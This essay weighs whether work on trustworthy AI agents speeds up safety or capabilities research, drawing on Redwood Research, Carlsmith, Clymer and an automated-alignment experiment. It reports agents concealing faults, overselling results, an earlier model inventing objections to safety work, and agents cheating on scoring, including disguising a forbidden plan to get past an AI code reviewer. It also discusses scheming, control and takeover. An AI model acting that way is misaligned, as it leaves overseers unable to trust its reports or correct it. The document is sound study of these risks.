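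Training agents to stay within their authorised limits directly reduces the rate of harm, provided they behave the same way outside training. Honest reporting mostly helps after harm has occurred. If an agent promptly admits to deleting a database, people may be able to restore it from a backup, but admitting to an attack on another company doesn't undo the attack. Honest reporting also makes harm more visible, so people can better judge how much to delegate.

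Training can also hide harm by accident. If a company penalises an agent only for the faults its reviewers notice, the agent may learn either to commit fewer faults or to conceal them better. Both would reduce complaints, so to tell which had happened, the company would need to check a sample of tasks using evidence other than the agent's own account.

Even a method that hides nothing can mislead people about the most serious risks. Suppose an agent makes ordinary mistakes in 100 of every 1,000 tasks and causes a serious incident in 2. A new method cuts the ordinary mistakes to 10 per 1,000 but leaves the rate of serious incidents unchanged. Users see the improvement every day and delegate 3,000 tasks instead of 1,000, so serious incidents rise from 2 to 6. The agent is more trustworthy in the sense that matters to most users. But if the serious incidents have a different cause, such as an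 agent pursuing its own aims, fewer ordinary mistakes are only weak evidence that serious incidents have become less likely.

People learn slowly about rare incidents. If incidents occur in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, a team has about a 14% chance of seeing none in 1,000 tasks. At half that rate, the chance is about 37%. So 1,000 tasks without an incident are only weak evidence that a method has halved the danger, and for a catastrophe that happens at most once, there would be no record to learn from.

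More trustworthy agents may also cause worse incidents, because people give them more important work. *AI Safety* (2024) illustrates this with a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps her climb higher first, which makes the fall worse. The argument holds if failure is certain and later failures do more harm. It is much weaker if better safety methods can prevent the worst failure, or if people use the extra time to prepare for it.

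Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned release. It also considered it the model with the greatest alignment-related risk, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic's risk report says that the model is more capable than any earlier one and that people use it more autonomously. Anthropic compared it to a careful, experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does. Mythos Preview's much greater skill also meant it could do more damage in any given task, so this isn't a clean case of risk compensation.

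Trustworthy agents could also raise the risk by making research cheaper. Jensen and colleagues model developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. They treat computing power as an example of a key input whose price could change, and trustworthy agents would similarly lower the price of research labour. If a developer multiplies its spending on both by m, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

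m^(α − θβ)

Here α and β describe how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with more resources, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If the competitors are identical, a cheaper input makes everyone safer only when α is greater than θβ. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, doubling spending on both safety and performance improves the odds of a safe outcome by 19% when θ is 0.5, but worsens them by 16% when θ is 1.5. Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI.

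The same effect weakens one reassuring result about competition, that companies at the performance boundary cannot respond to safer methods by taking more risk. Modeling Cooperation notes that the model leaves out safety improvements that lead researchers to technologies beyond the current boundary. Trust work could easily lead to such technologies, since it speeds up AI research. In the two-developer example, with S at 8, moving the boundary from 2 to 4 would lower the chance of survival from 78% to 61%. Modeling Cooperation expects companies to offset safety gains less in this way than they do when they are far from the boundary.

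### Would a richer developer spend more on safety?

A developer that gets more useful work from its agents may be willing to give up more of it for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers who must sacrifice some usefulness to make an AI system safer, for instance by adding safeguards that slow it down. Someone who wants more safety can find techniques that achieve more for the same sacrifice, or try to increase the "safety budget", the amount of usefulness the developer is willing to give up.

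According to the essay, capabilities research increases the safety budget if progress has diminishing returns, because a developer that is already moving quickly loses less by giving up a little speed. If this is right, the capabilities progress that trust work produces as a side effect is partly good for safety.

Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build a powerful system, and its only rival will finish in 15. The developer can spend 3 months on safety without losing its lead. If trustworthy agents make its work 11% faster, it needs 10.8 months and can spend 4.2 months on safety, a 40% increase. But if the rival uses the same agents, it finishes in 13.5 months, which leaves the developer 2.7 months for safety. The developer's safety team also works 11% faster, so it gets about as much done as it would have in 3 months without agents, but safety work that agents cannot speed up gets less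 time.

So in this example, usefulness increases the safety budget only if the developer gains more than its rivals do. Redwood Research acknowledges that capability advances spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. When a safety researcher publishes a method, it becomes available to every company at once.

The argument also assumes a developer that wants the right things. It works best for what the essay calls a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the values and beliefs of someone worried about safety but faces outside pressure, such as a competitor a year behind. Such a developer would use any spare time to reduce the risk.

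A developer that takes the risk less seriously has no such reason to spend its gains on safety. Its staff may still force it to, for example by threatening to quit, and Redwood Research expects them to choose effective measures if they understand the risk. But how much they can make the company spend depends on how badly it needs them, so agents that can do more of the staff's work may weaken the threat.

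Companies may also adopt safety measures to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. They will then spend on what those groups notice and ask for, which may do little to reduce the worst risks. The essay's author thinks such cases are plausibly more important than simple bargaining, and says the model is a poor guide to them. The author has also become relatively more interested in pushing companies to make larger sacrifices for safety than in finding techniques that require only small ones.

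trammell's model helps to show when extra usefulness would make even a self-interested developer more careful. In that model, C = 0 stands for the most capable system that carries no risk, so anything the developer gains from such a system is part of k. Suppose S is 4 and trust work makes these safe systems more useful, raising k from 1 to 2. The developer now has more to lose and lowers C from 3 to 2, and the chance of survival rises from 47% to 61%.

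Making the risky systems more useful has the opposite effect. Suppose S is 2, k is 1, and trust work doubles the benefit of each unit of capability without making it safer. The developer then raises C from 1 to 1.5, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%. A method for making agents honest would often make both modest and risky systems more useful, because a company can use it for a modest coding assistant and for the agents that build its most powerful model. Its effect on the developer's caution depends on which of them it improves more.

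## Does automating safety research require trustworthy agents?

If people will soon need AI agents to do most safety research, leaving the agents' faults unfixed also does harm, and a researcher has to weigh that against the harm from faster AI progress.

### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI systems speed up the research that makes AI even more capable. In the other, people safely use AI systems, for instance to do alignment research, and so get better at handling the next systems. He is most afraid that the first loop will run at full speed while safety research still depends on people, who are few and work slowly.

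Suppose a company needs 18 months to build its next model, and its safety team needs 12 months to learn how to make that model safe, so the safety team finishes 6 months early. If AI triples the speed of capabilities research but doesn't speed up safety research, the model is ready in 6 months and the company has to hold it back for another 6. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast, the company builds the model in less than 2 months and has to wait about 10 more before using it, with a similar wait for every later model. To avoid waiting, it would have to make the safety team nearly seven times as fast.

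Carlsmith calls this holding back "capability restraint". He thinks it is extremely important but doubts the world will manage a great deal of it, such as a sustained global pause. Without that much restraint, he thinks the outcome depends heavily on whether people can automate alignment research safely. Human researchers might still be enough if alignment turned out to be easy or powerful AI were a long way off, but he wouldn't count on either.

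Carlsmith's target is what the alignment researcher Jan Leike called an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith argues that it is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence directly could build the MVP first and use its help. People who couldn't build an aligned superintelligence alone might still be able to build the MVP. He notes that capabilities researchers already think this way, since they expect to automate their own work step by step rather than have people build superintelligence unaided.

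Carlsmith is sceptical that safety researchers should restrict themselves much because of capabilities externalities. Companies already spend so much on capabilities that he expects safety-motivated work to add relatively little. Like Christiano's similar estimate, this is less reassuring about a method that raises the output of everyone who uses it. Carlsmith also says that people can concentrate on making good use of AI labour once it exists, without making it arrive sooner. That does little to support trust work, because its main near-term effect is to make agents usable sooner.

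### What a handoff demands

An alignment MVP might still work under human supervision. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, is about going further, to a handoff that would also leave AI systems to build their own successors and deal with outside dangers such as a reckless competitor. Greenblatt and Stastny think this is probably the best available plan if people are badly rushed and can't get more time, but they also say that a rushed handoff would be hugely risky and that more time would be much better.

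The demands are far above what anyone asks of a coding agent. The AI systems must not be scheming, and they must accept shutdown and modification by the people officially in charge. Their research ability and judgement should match those of top human experts, including on philosophical questions where nobody can check the answer. They also have to stay that way while they work, and Greenblatt and Stastny imagine thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. At that speed, each copy does more than 12 years of work in three months, which is long enough for the copies to drift from their original aims or talk one another into false beliefs. Even so, Greenblatt and Stastny guess that the hardest part is getting AI systems that safely match experts for about a month, and that extending this to a decade is easier.

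Greenblatt and Stastny mostly reject the common objection that AI safety experts disagree too deeply for anyone to say what good judgement looks like. They name four well-known people in the field who disagree a great deal, and think an AI with judgement as good as any one of theirs would probably be good enough. Poor choices within that range might make the work several times slower. Human researchers would bring the same disagreements to the work, so the objection isn't a reason to prefer them to AIs.

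Greenblatt and Stastny would hand off to AI systems only slightly more capable than the handoff requires. They expect weaker systems to be less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and less able to seize power. A thief could also do less with a stolen copy. A more capable system would work faster, but people would need at least a few months to prepare a safe handoff anyway. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore think it matters little whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times as fast as a person.

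That depends on how much work is left. Ten years of research would take six months at 20 times human speed and about a week at 500 times, a large difference to a company with a three-month lead. Greenblatt and Stastny reply that the first AI systems can decide for themselves whether to build and trust more capable successors, after studying the question for far longer, in effect, than people could. They are less sure how capable those first systems must be at minimum. They guess that the work doesn't require learning from a few examples as well as top experts do. If it does, the same systems might quickly become vastly superhuman by training on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

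The first systems wouldn't have to be perfect, because part of their job would be to make their successors better aligned and wiser. Greenblatt and Stastny say that systems good enough to start this process are in a "Basin of Good Deference". Whether the process works depends on how many faults each generation fixes and how many it introduces. Suppose the first generation has 100 serious faults. If each generation fixes half the faults before passing its design on, but introduces 10 new ones, the number falls to 60, then 40, and settles at 20. If each generation fixes only a tenth and introduces 20, the number rises to 110, then 119, and approaches 200.

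Overselling is dangerous here because improving the next generation's alignment is itself hard to check. An agent that skips the difficult parts of a project and reports success would probably do the same with this work, and people might see a glowing report whether or not the alignment had improved. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but they don't know how hard it is to reach. With a good start, they tentatively estimate a more than 90% chance that the AI systems would manage the risks, even with only about a month's lead over competitors, so most of the difficulty is in getting that start.

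They mostly set scheming aside in their post, although they consider avoiding it a large fraction of the difficulty. An agent could admit to every coding error and still be scheming. Preparing for a handoff is therefore a reason to work on honest coding reports only to the extent that the honesty carries over to tasks and motives that people can't check.

### The same work from a more dangerous model

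In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives a reason to want trustworthy agents well before any handoff. An agent that cuts corners does less useful safety research than its abilities allow, so people need a more capable model to get the same amount done. But the chance that a model is scheming, and the damage it could do if it were, depend mostly on its underlying capability and much less on how well its developer has trained it to do a good job. People who rely on untrustworthy agents therefore take on more risk to get the same amount of safety research.

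More capability might not make up the difference. Greenblatt has the impression that AI systems are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check. He extrapolates from this to a future he calls "Slopolis", in which highly capable AI systems still produce poor work that looks good, perhaps without knowing that it is poor. At the start of 2025 he thought the future might be full of blatant and increasingly sophisticated cheating, but in his Redwood Research essay he says Slopolis is more likely around the time AI fully automates AI research.

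The argument compares models by capability and leaves out dates. The faults that spoil safety research also slow down the capabilities team, and Greenblatt and Stastny point out that if companies never manage to fix them, highly dangerous AI will come later. Suppose safety researchers have T months between the time when agents become useful and the time when AI becomes too dangerous to study safely. If trust work speeds up safety research by a fraction b and capabilities research by a fraction s, the amount of safety research they finish is equivalent to

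T(1 + b)/(1 + s)

months at the old pace. With 12 months, a 50% gain for safety and a 20% gain for capabilities, they have only 10 months but do 15 months' worth of research. If the gains are the other way round, they have 8 months and do 9.6 months' worth. So the argument succeeds only if trustworthy agents help safety research more than capabilities research. Even in the good case, people negotiating a treaty lose two months.

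### Would supervised assistants be enough?

Safety researchers can get a lot of help from AI without a handoff. Carlsmith notes that people could let automated research run and step in only when they found a problem. How well this works depends on how easily people can judge the research. For some tasks, they can check whether a score improved. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people have a good record of judging experiments and predictions. Conceptual research is harder, because people can judge an argument about how a future AI might behave only by thinking about it. Their record in philosophy and political debate suggests that they aren't very good at this.

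Carlsmith would automate the experimental research first and use it to help automate the rest. AI researchers could, for example, run a huge number of experiments on how models trained on tasks people can check behave on tasks people can't. He would even consider getting experimental research from AI systems that might be scheming, though he says the idea should scare people and prefers to look for another plan first. People would have to check the results well enough to catch sabotage, stop the AI from holding back its best work, and prevent it from escaping. If they could do all this, they could automate some safety research with agents they don't trust, though checking the work would take a lot of effort.

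*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, a 2025 post by Josh Clymer, responds to the objection that people who don't know how to solve alignment will only train AI to repeat their own bad ideas persuasively. Clymer proposes grading how an agent investigates a question, such as whether it identifies the important uncertainties and how it responds to evidence. Graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. To test the result, a developer could withhold all data from after 2020 and see whether the agents forecast later events or rediscover later research findings. In the discussion under the post, people disagreed widely about what such assistants could achieve.

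The developer would then put important questions, such as whether to release a model, to several agents trained in slightly different ways. Clymer expects their conclusions to be better than those people would reach themselves, though not perfect. He says the proposal fails if the agents are badly misaligned at the start or become so as their research gets harder, and he thinks preventing this should be the main focus of AI safety researchers. His plan therefore depends on demanding work to make agents trustworthy.

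Critics in the comments doubted that the grading would work. One wrote that bad research can look carefully reasoned, so ranking agents by how well they reason takes as much time and expertise as ranking their conclusions. A commenter sympathetic to Clymer pointed out that agents can speed up safety research without being good enough for a handoff. They guessed that agents able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but without any interesting ideas of their own, could speed up safety work by 5 to 10 times if they were cheap and fast enough.

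A critic replied that more than 90% of safety research would have to consist of such tasks. Researchers often need to understand the details of an experiment to learn from it, and they lose time when the agent makes mistakes. The critic also thought that solving alignment takes a deep understanding of intelligence, and that week-long experiments won't be the main way people gain it.

The arithmetic supports the critic's figure. If agents take over a fraction f of the work, and each delegated task still costs people a fraction r of the time it would take by hand, the speed-up is

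1/(1 − f + fr)

If delegated tasks take no human time, agents must do 80% of the work for a fivefold speed-up and 90% for a tenfold one. If each delegated task still takes people a tenth of the original time, these figures rise to 89% and 100%. In the earlier example of a 10-hour task, people spent 5.2 hours even with the honest agent, so delegating every task at that rate would less than double the researchers' speed. To work the suggested 5 to 10 times faster, they would have to spend at most a fifth to a tenth as long on each delegated task as they would doing it by hand. Supervised assistants would also have to be very trustworthy to be that useful.

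The two commenters also disagreed about what ordinary machine-learning research can achieve. The one sympathetic to Clymer guessed that a huge amount of it, done very well once powerful AI systems are available to experiment on, would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The critic called this 90% reduction too optimistic, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together and people would make mistakes carrying them out. The critic thought that letting nearly human-level AI systems run all these experiments would be "pure chaos", and that researchers would do better to work on understanding intelligence now. Both accepted that they were guessing. Agents have improved greatly since then, but that alone doesn't show how much of alignment research consists of experiments.

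### Trust or skill as the tighter limit

The critic wasn't sure that AI systems doing research would help on balance, given the burden of supervising them and the problems of trust and misalignment. The 2026 LessWrong post on work that needs calendar time similarly claims that the bigger obstacle to handoffs is making AI systems trustworthy enough, rather than skilled enough.

The cost formula for a delegated task gives a way to test the claim. Suppose an agent became perfectly skilled but people had no reason to believe it, so they checked its work as before. Each task would then cost them c, the hours spent checking. Now suppose instead that its skill stayed the same, but it reported every failure and people could rely on its reports. They would only have to redo the failures, which would cost (1 − p)h hours on average, where p is the chance of success and h the time by hand. Trust is the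 tighter limit when

c > (1 − p)h

| Task that takes 10 hours by hand | Human hours with perfect skill, same checking | Human hours with same skill, perfect trust |
|---|---|---|
| 60% success, 3 hours of checking | 3 | 4 |
| 90% success, 3 hours of checking | 3 | 1 |
| 60% success, 8 hours of checking | 8 | 4 |

The claim is therefore wrong for the first task, where more skill would save more time. It becomes right as agents grow more skilled, and it is right even for mediocre agents when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. Greenblatt thinks checking may take that long for the hardest conceptual tasks. One commenter on Clymer's post said that with unusual algorithms, finding and fixing a language model's mistakes seemed to take longer than writing the code from scratch.

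When lack of trust limits automation more than lack of ability does, someone who wants to automate safety research should prefer alignment work to building new abilities, such as skill at philosophical reasoning. Making an agent more skilled saves people little time if they must still check all its work, and it may make the agent more dangerous. Alignment work that makes an existing model more trustworthy lets them get more usable research from it. Perfect trust is only an ideal, because nobody knows how to build an agent that reports every failure, and no agent can report a mistake it hasn't noticed.

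### Agents that try and still get it wrong

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, worries about mistakes of that kind. Responding to Greenblatt's April essay, he distinguished an AI that doesn't try very hard, perhaps because it cares more about appearing to succeed, from one that tries hard but isn't good enough at difficult alignment problems. He suggested that innocent mistakes may be the more serious danger because they are harder to see, whereas people notice laziness and overselling even on easy tasks. If developers fix those faults, AI systems may seem well aligned and still produce wrong solutions to hard problems, which convince both the people reading them and the systems themselves.

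Trust work could make this worse by removing a useful warning. Suppose two agents each solve 40 out of 100 hard alignment problems. The first is visibly sloppy, so people check everything and find 40 of its 60 failures. The second admits to 30 failures but believes its other 30 wrong answers are right. If people stop checking because the agent has always been honest with them, 30 wrong answers go into the design of the next model instead of 20. The second agent is more honest and equally capable, but people end up worse off because they trust it with problems it can't solve.

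Human researchers make innocent mistakes too, but slowly enough for colleagues to find many of them. Agents working at 50 times human speed could build ten years' worth of human research on a mistake in less than three months. Clymer's test with withheld data would help measure such errors, at least on problems that people have since solved. For unsolved problems, developers would have to judge how well the agents' record on solved ones predicts their accuracy.

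Wei Dai's distinction weakens the case for trust work less than it might seem, because an agent that doesn't try can't be relied on to solve hard problems either. But a handoff requires more than honesty and effort. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want tests that measure ability and alignment together, on tasks as close as possible to the ones people won't be able to check. They expect such tests to be hard to build, and to go badly if people have only a few months.

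### If people choose a long pause

All this assumes that AI will have to do most safety research. Someone who rejects that assumption can hope for a pause long enough for people to do the research. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready.

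A delay until 2040 would give human researchers more than 13 years. That is far longer than the months in most handoff plans, but only about half the 25 years that Soares's example requires for work that can't be hurried. Greenblatt and Stastny would be content with a pause of several decades for people to work on alignment, but they think it would probably be harder to achieve than a successful handoff.

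A long pause would also leave time to enhance human researchers, for example with brain-computer interfaces. Carlsmith discusses a faster route, using AI to develop whole brain emulation (copying a human mind into software). Emulated researchers could work at the speed of AI and might have human values from the start. He expects most versions of this plan to need a significant slowdown too, and he thinks it unwise to rely on either option.

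A researcher who wants a long pause in AI development has little reason to work on making agents trustworthy now. During the pause, people would do most of the safety research, so better agents would help less. The work would also speed up AI progress, leaving less time to agree on the pause. The researcher would do better to work on the agreement or on ways to verify it, and to leave making coding agents honest to the companies that sell them.

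But if a pause stops companies from building more capable models, their capabilities teams can do little harm with the time that honest agents save them, and safety researchers can use the same agents to get more done each year. A pause that only limited the size of training runs would offer less protection, because companies could use their agents to look for better algorithms and apply them when the limits ended.

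A short pause makes trust work more valuable. People would not have time to finish alignment research on their own, but according to Greenblatt and Stastny, a few extra years would make it much easier to test whether AI systems are fit for a handoff. A researcher who wants a long pause but gives it a 10% chance still has to consider what would help in the other 90% of cases, where people may hand safety research to whatever agents they have.

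## Which gains more from trustworthy agents, safety research or capabilities research?

Trustworthy agents would speed up both kinds of research. If safety research speeds up more, people will know more about controlling dangerous AI by the time it arrives, even though it arrives sooner. Greenblatt thinks safety research has more to gain because dishonest agents currently harm it more than they harm capabilities research. But capabilities teams are better placed to use almost any improvement in agents, so they could gain more from a particular method even if he is right about the harm.

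### Where dishonesty does the most damage

In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that overselling and similar faults hurt safety research more than capabilities research. He calls the difference modest now but expects it to grow, because companies will fix the faults that cost them the most money, and those tend to be easy to notice and measure. He also expects the gap between agents' performance on easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks to widen as agents do more of the work.

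Greenblatt thinks another fault already hurts safety research significantly more than capabilities research. When he gives agents conceptual or writing tasks, where a program can't help judge the result, they barely seem to try. This matters most if safety research includes broad questions of strategy, such as how society should handle much more powerful AI. He has also heard that an earlier Anthropic model invented bad reasons why a safety project wouldn't help, apparently because it disliked that kind of research. He couldn't clearly reproduce this with a single prompt on Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so it is only weak evidence of a bias against safety work.

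How much damage a dishonest agent does depends on how people check its work. Carlsmith sorts research into three grades by how easily people can evaluate it, regardless of how much original thought it took. The easiest to check is "number-go-up" work, which people judge by a score. Next is "normal science", which they can test with experiments or mathematics. The hardest is "conceptual research", which they can only argue over. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

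Capabilities research has a lot of work aimed at improving a measured score and some normal science. Safety research has some work of the first kind, such as reducing how often a model cheats, and a great deal of normal science. It also has more questions that people can settle only by argument, such as how a future AI might deceive its developers. An agent's false claim of success can do much more harm when readers have only its reasoning to go on than when a test score exposes the claim.

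Normal science also contains judgements that are hard to check. A reader of Carlsmith's essay gave an example from biology, where published figures for how long it takes to reabsorb a chemical signal between nerve cells differ about tenfold. Repeating the experiments would reproduce both figures. The reader thinks one experiment measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells, rather than its reabsorption. Someone has to suspect this mistake before anyone can test for it. The reader added that people can usually confirm a flaw an AI finds in a paper, but can't confirm an AI's claim that nothing is missing.

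Capabilities researchers face the same problem with a paper on a new training method, so companies have a reason to solve it, which Carlsmith finds somewhat reassuring. An agent that tells developers what they want to hear could spoil a company's plan for building more capable AI, and so slow capabilities research too. But mistakes in safety research can do far more harm. A company can repeat a failed training run, whereas a mistake in the case for a model's safety could lead it to release a dangerous model.

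Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that tasks without clear criteria are especially common in alignment research. Capabilities researchers can usually measure the property they want to improve, but alignment researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

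Combining this evidence is hard even if every experiment is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Suppose people start with even odds that the model is scheming, and each result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on one doubtful assumption and together provide no more evidence than a single paper would, the chance is still 33%. An agent could report all ten experiments truthfully and still badly misjudge the combined evidence.

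Making agents honest would prevent only some of the harm they do to safety research. Bowkis and colleagues expect some errors to survive human review even if the agents aren't scheming, partly because training on human approval doesn't remove the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. They also expect agents to make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a scheming test. The agent might not realize it had spoiled the experiment.

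### Who can use an improvement first

Untrustworthy agents do more damage to safety research, so it could gain more from a method that fixed agents' faults where they are worst. But a particular method may fix those faults elsewhere. For example, training an agent to admit that its code failed a test is most useful to people whose work has such tests.

Capabilities teams also have more agents, more computing power and clearer measures of success. A method that saves everyone a tenth of their time gives a team of 1,000 the same proportional gain as a team of 50, so size alone doesn't mean capabilities research speeds up more. But a larger team can spend more effort adapting agents to its work, and Carlsmith notes that AI systems are generally much better at tasks where people have made that effort. Alignment is also a young field, with fewer examples to train agents on and fewer experts to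 give them feedback.

A 2026 Alignment Forum post forecasts which areas of research AI will speed up tenfold first. It scores five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI can more easily speed up the area. The table shows the average scores for each field.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
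| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

In the forecast, most capabilities research speeds up first. Improving the software that turns a model into an agent scores highest, at 7.3, and alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.0. The main exception is finding better algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, which scores only 5.4 because it needs so much computing power. Three safety areas score higher than that. They are tests for dangerous capabilities (5.9), interpretability (5.5) and AI control (5.8), which develops ways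 to use AI safely even if it is scheming.

Differences in feedback clarity account for nearly all of the gap between the safety and capabilities areas. If the safety areas had the same average feedback score as the capabilities areas, their weighted average would rise from 5.2 to 6.4. Work on making agents trustworthy could produce some of this increase if it made agents reliable on tasks where people can't give clear feedback.

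But the result depends heavily on the weights, which are one person's judgement. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the gap from 1.2 points to about 0.1. The forecast was made in around a week, with three AI chatbots used for part of the scoring, and it leaves out the effects of partial automation. The scores also describe how easily AI can speed up each area, not how much each area would gain from more honest agents.

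Another reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that any effort could reverse the order, thinking capabilities research might be easier to automate. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but people have to assess alignment using their own faulty judgement. If the reader is right, work on trustworthy agents could narrow the gap between the fields without closing it.

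### A model of the two fields

A simple model shows how a gain in trustworthiness could help or hurt safety research overall. Suppose people can delegate a share f of a field's work, and the delegated work then runs 10 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole field speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/10)

Suppose capabilities researchers can delegate 60% of their work and safety researchers only 30%, because more safety work is hard to check. Suppose also that dangerous AI would be 10 years away without any help from agents. The table compares two improvements. One makes agents more reliable in general, which raises the delegated share to 80% for capabilities and 40% for safety. The other helps mainly with hard-to-check work and raises the shares to 65% and 60%. These shares are invented.

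| | Capabilities speed | Safety speed | Safety speed ÷ capabilities speed | Years until dangerous AI | Safety research done by then, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Agents before the improvement | 2.17 | 1.37 | 0.63 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| General reliability gain | 3.57 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Gain on hard-to-check work | 2.41 | 2.17 | 0.90 | 4.2 | 9.0 |

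As in the earlier 12-month example, the amount of safety research people finish before dangerous AI arrives depends on how fast safety research moves relative to capabilities research. Here it is 10 years' worth of research multiplied by the ratio of those speeds. With the general gain, safety researchers work faster than before but finish about two years' less research, because dangerous AI arrives so much sooner. They finish nearly three years' more than before if the gain is on hard-to-check work.

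Even the second improvement brings dangerous AI closer by about 10%, or five months. Anyone whose work can't be hurried, such as a treaty negotiator, loses those months and gets little in return. Safety researchers still finish less than they would in a world without agents, because the ratio remains below 1.

An equal gain in delegation isn't enough to help safety. If both fields could delegate another 10% of their original work, the ratio would fall from 0.63 to 0.58, because the capabilities team has less slow work left and removing the same amount speeds it up proportionally more. With these starting shares, the safety share has to rise by about 1.6 percentage points for every point that the capabilities share rises to keep the ratio at 0.63.

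The direction of these results doesn't depend on the tenfold speed-up. If delegated work ran only twice as fast, the ratio would start at 0.82, fall to 0.75 with the general gain and rise to 0.96 with the gain on hard-to-check work. A twofold speed-up may be more realistic for now, since delegating the 10-hour task in the earlier example to an honest agent still took 5.2 hours of a person's time.

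The general gain is more sensitive to how much capabilities research depends on computing power. Suppose the capabilities team spends 30% of its time waiting for experiments that agents can't shorten. The team can then delegate at most 70% of its work, and the general gain lowers the ratio only to 0.58. If waiting takes up 40%, the team has already delegated everything it can, and the same gain raises the ratio to 0.72. A researcher who thinks computing power is the main limit on capabilities research therefore has much less reason to worry about general trust work.

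Companies can partly overcome this limit by using agents to design experiments that need less computing power. Safety researchers also have to wait for experiments, although Carlsmith notes that theirs often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments do.

### Safety work that a score can check

Agents can already do some safety research even if people don't trust them much. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

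Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The program ran three to five tests of the fault and combined the results into one score, which was zero if any one result failed to improve. It also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know about one further test that Chen and colleagues held back.

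The top-scoring methods improved the model's result on the held-back test for all ten faults. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents had only one test to optimise, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests, so the result depended on people choosing several good tests beforehand.

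For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no clear difference, which suggests that agents don't need much human direction once they have a good set of tests.

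Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In about two-thirds of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score. Other agents imitated the format of a test in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed their code. None of these attempts became the reported method for any fault. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that other agents might.

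More honest agents would have made less difference here than in most research, because the hidden test, separate scoring and code review already left people with much less need to trust the agents. People had to build these safeguards only once and could then use them for hundreds of attempts. An honest agent would mainly have saved them the effort of looking for cheating.

The experiment is also a warning to anyone planning trust work on measurable faults. Trust work tries to reduce deception and reward hacking, among other things. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Two of the three named authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. A company that can run this process on its own models will probably catch up quickly with an outside researcher working on the same tests.

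In an early trial, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an AI-run audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the audit score. The trial shows that an agent can bring a strong model close to its developer's own result on known faults, but not how the model would behave in situations the audit didn't cover.

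It is also unclear whether agents can do the rest of alignment research at this pace. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each attempt much slower to judge. Five agents that each spent three days on an attempt would need about three months for 150 attempts, even if their reports were honest. Chen and colleagues worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities.

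### Research without a score

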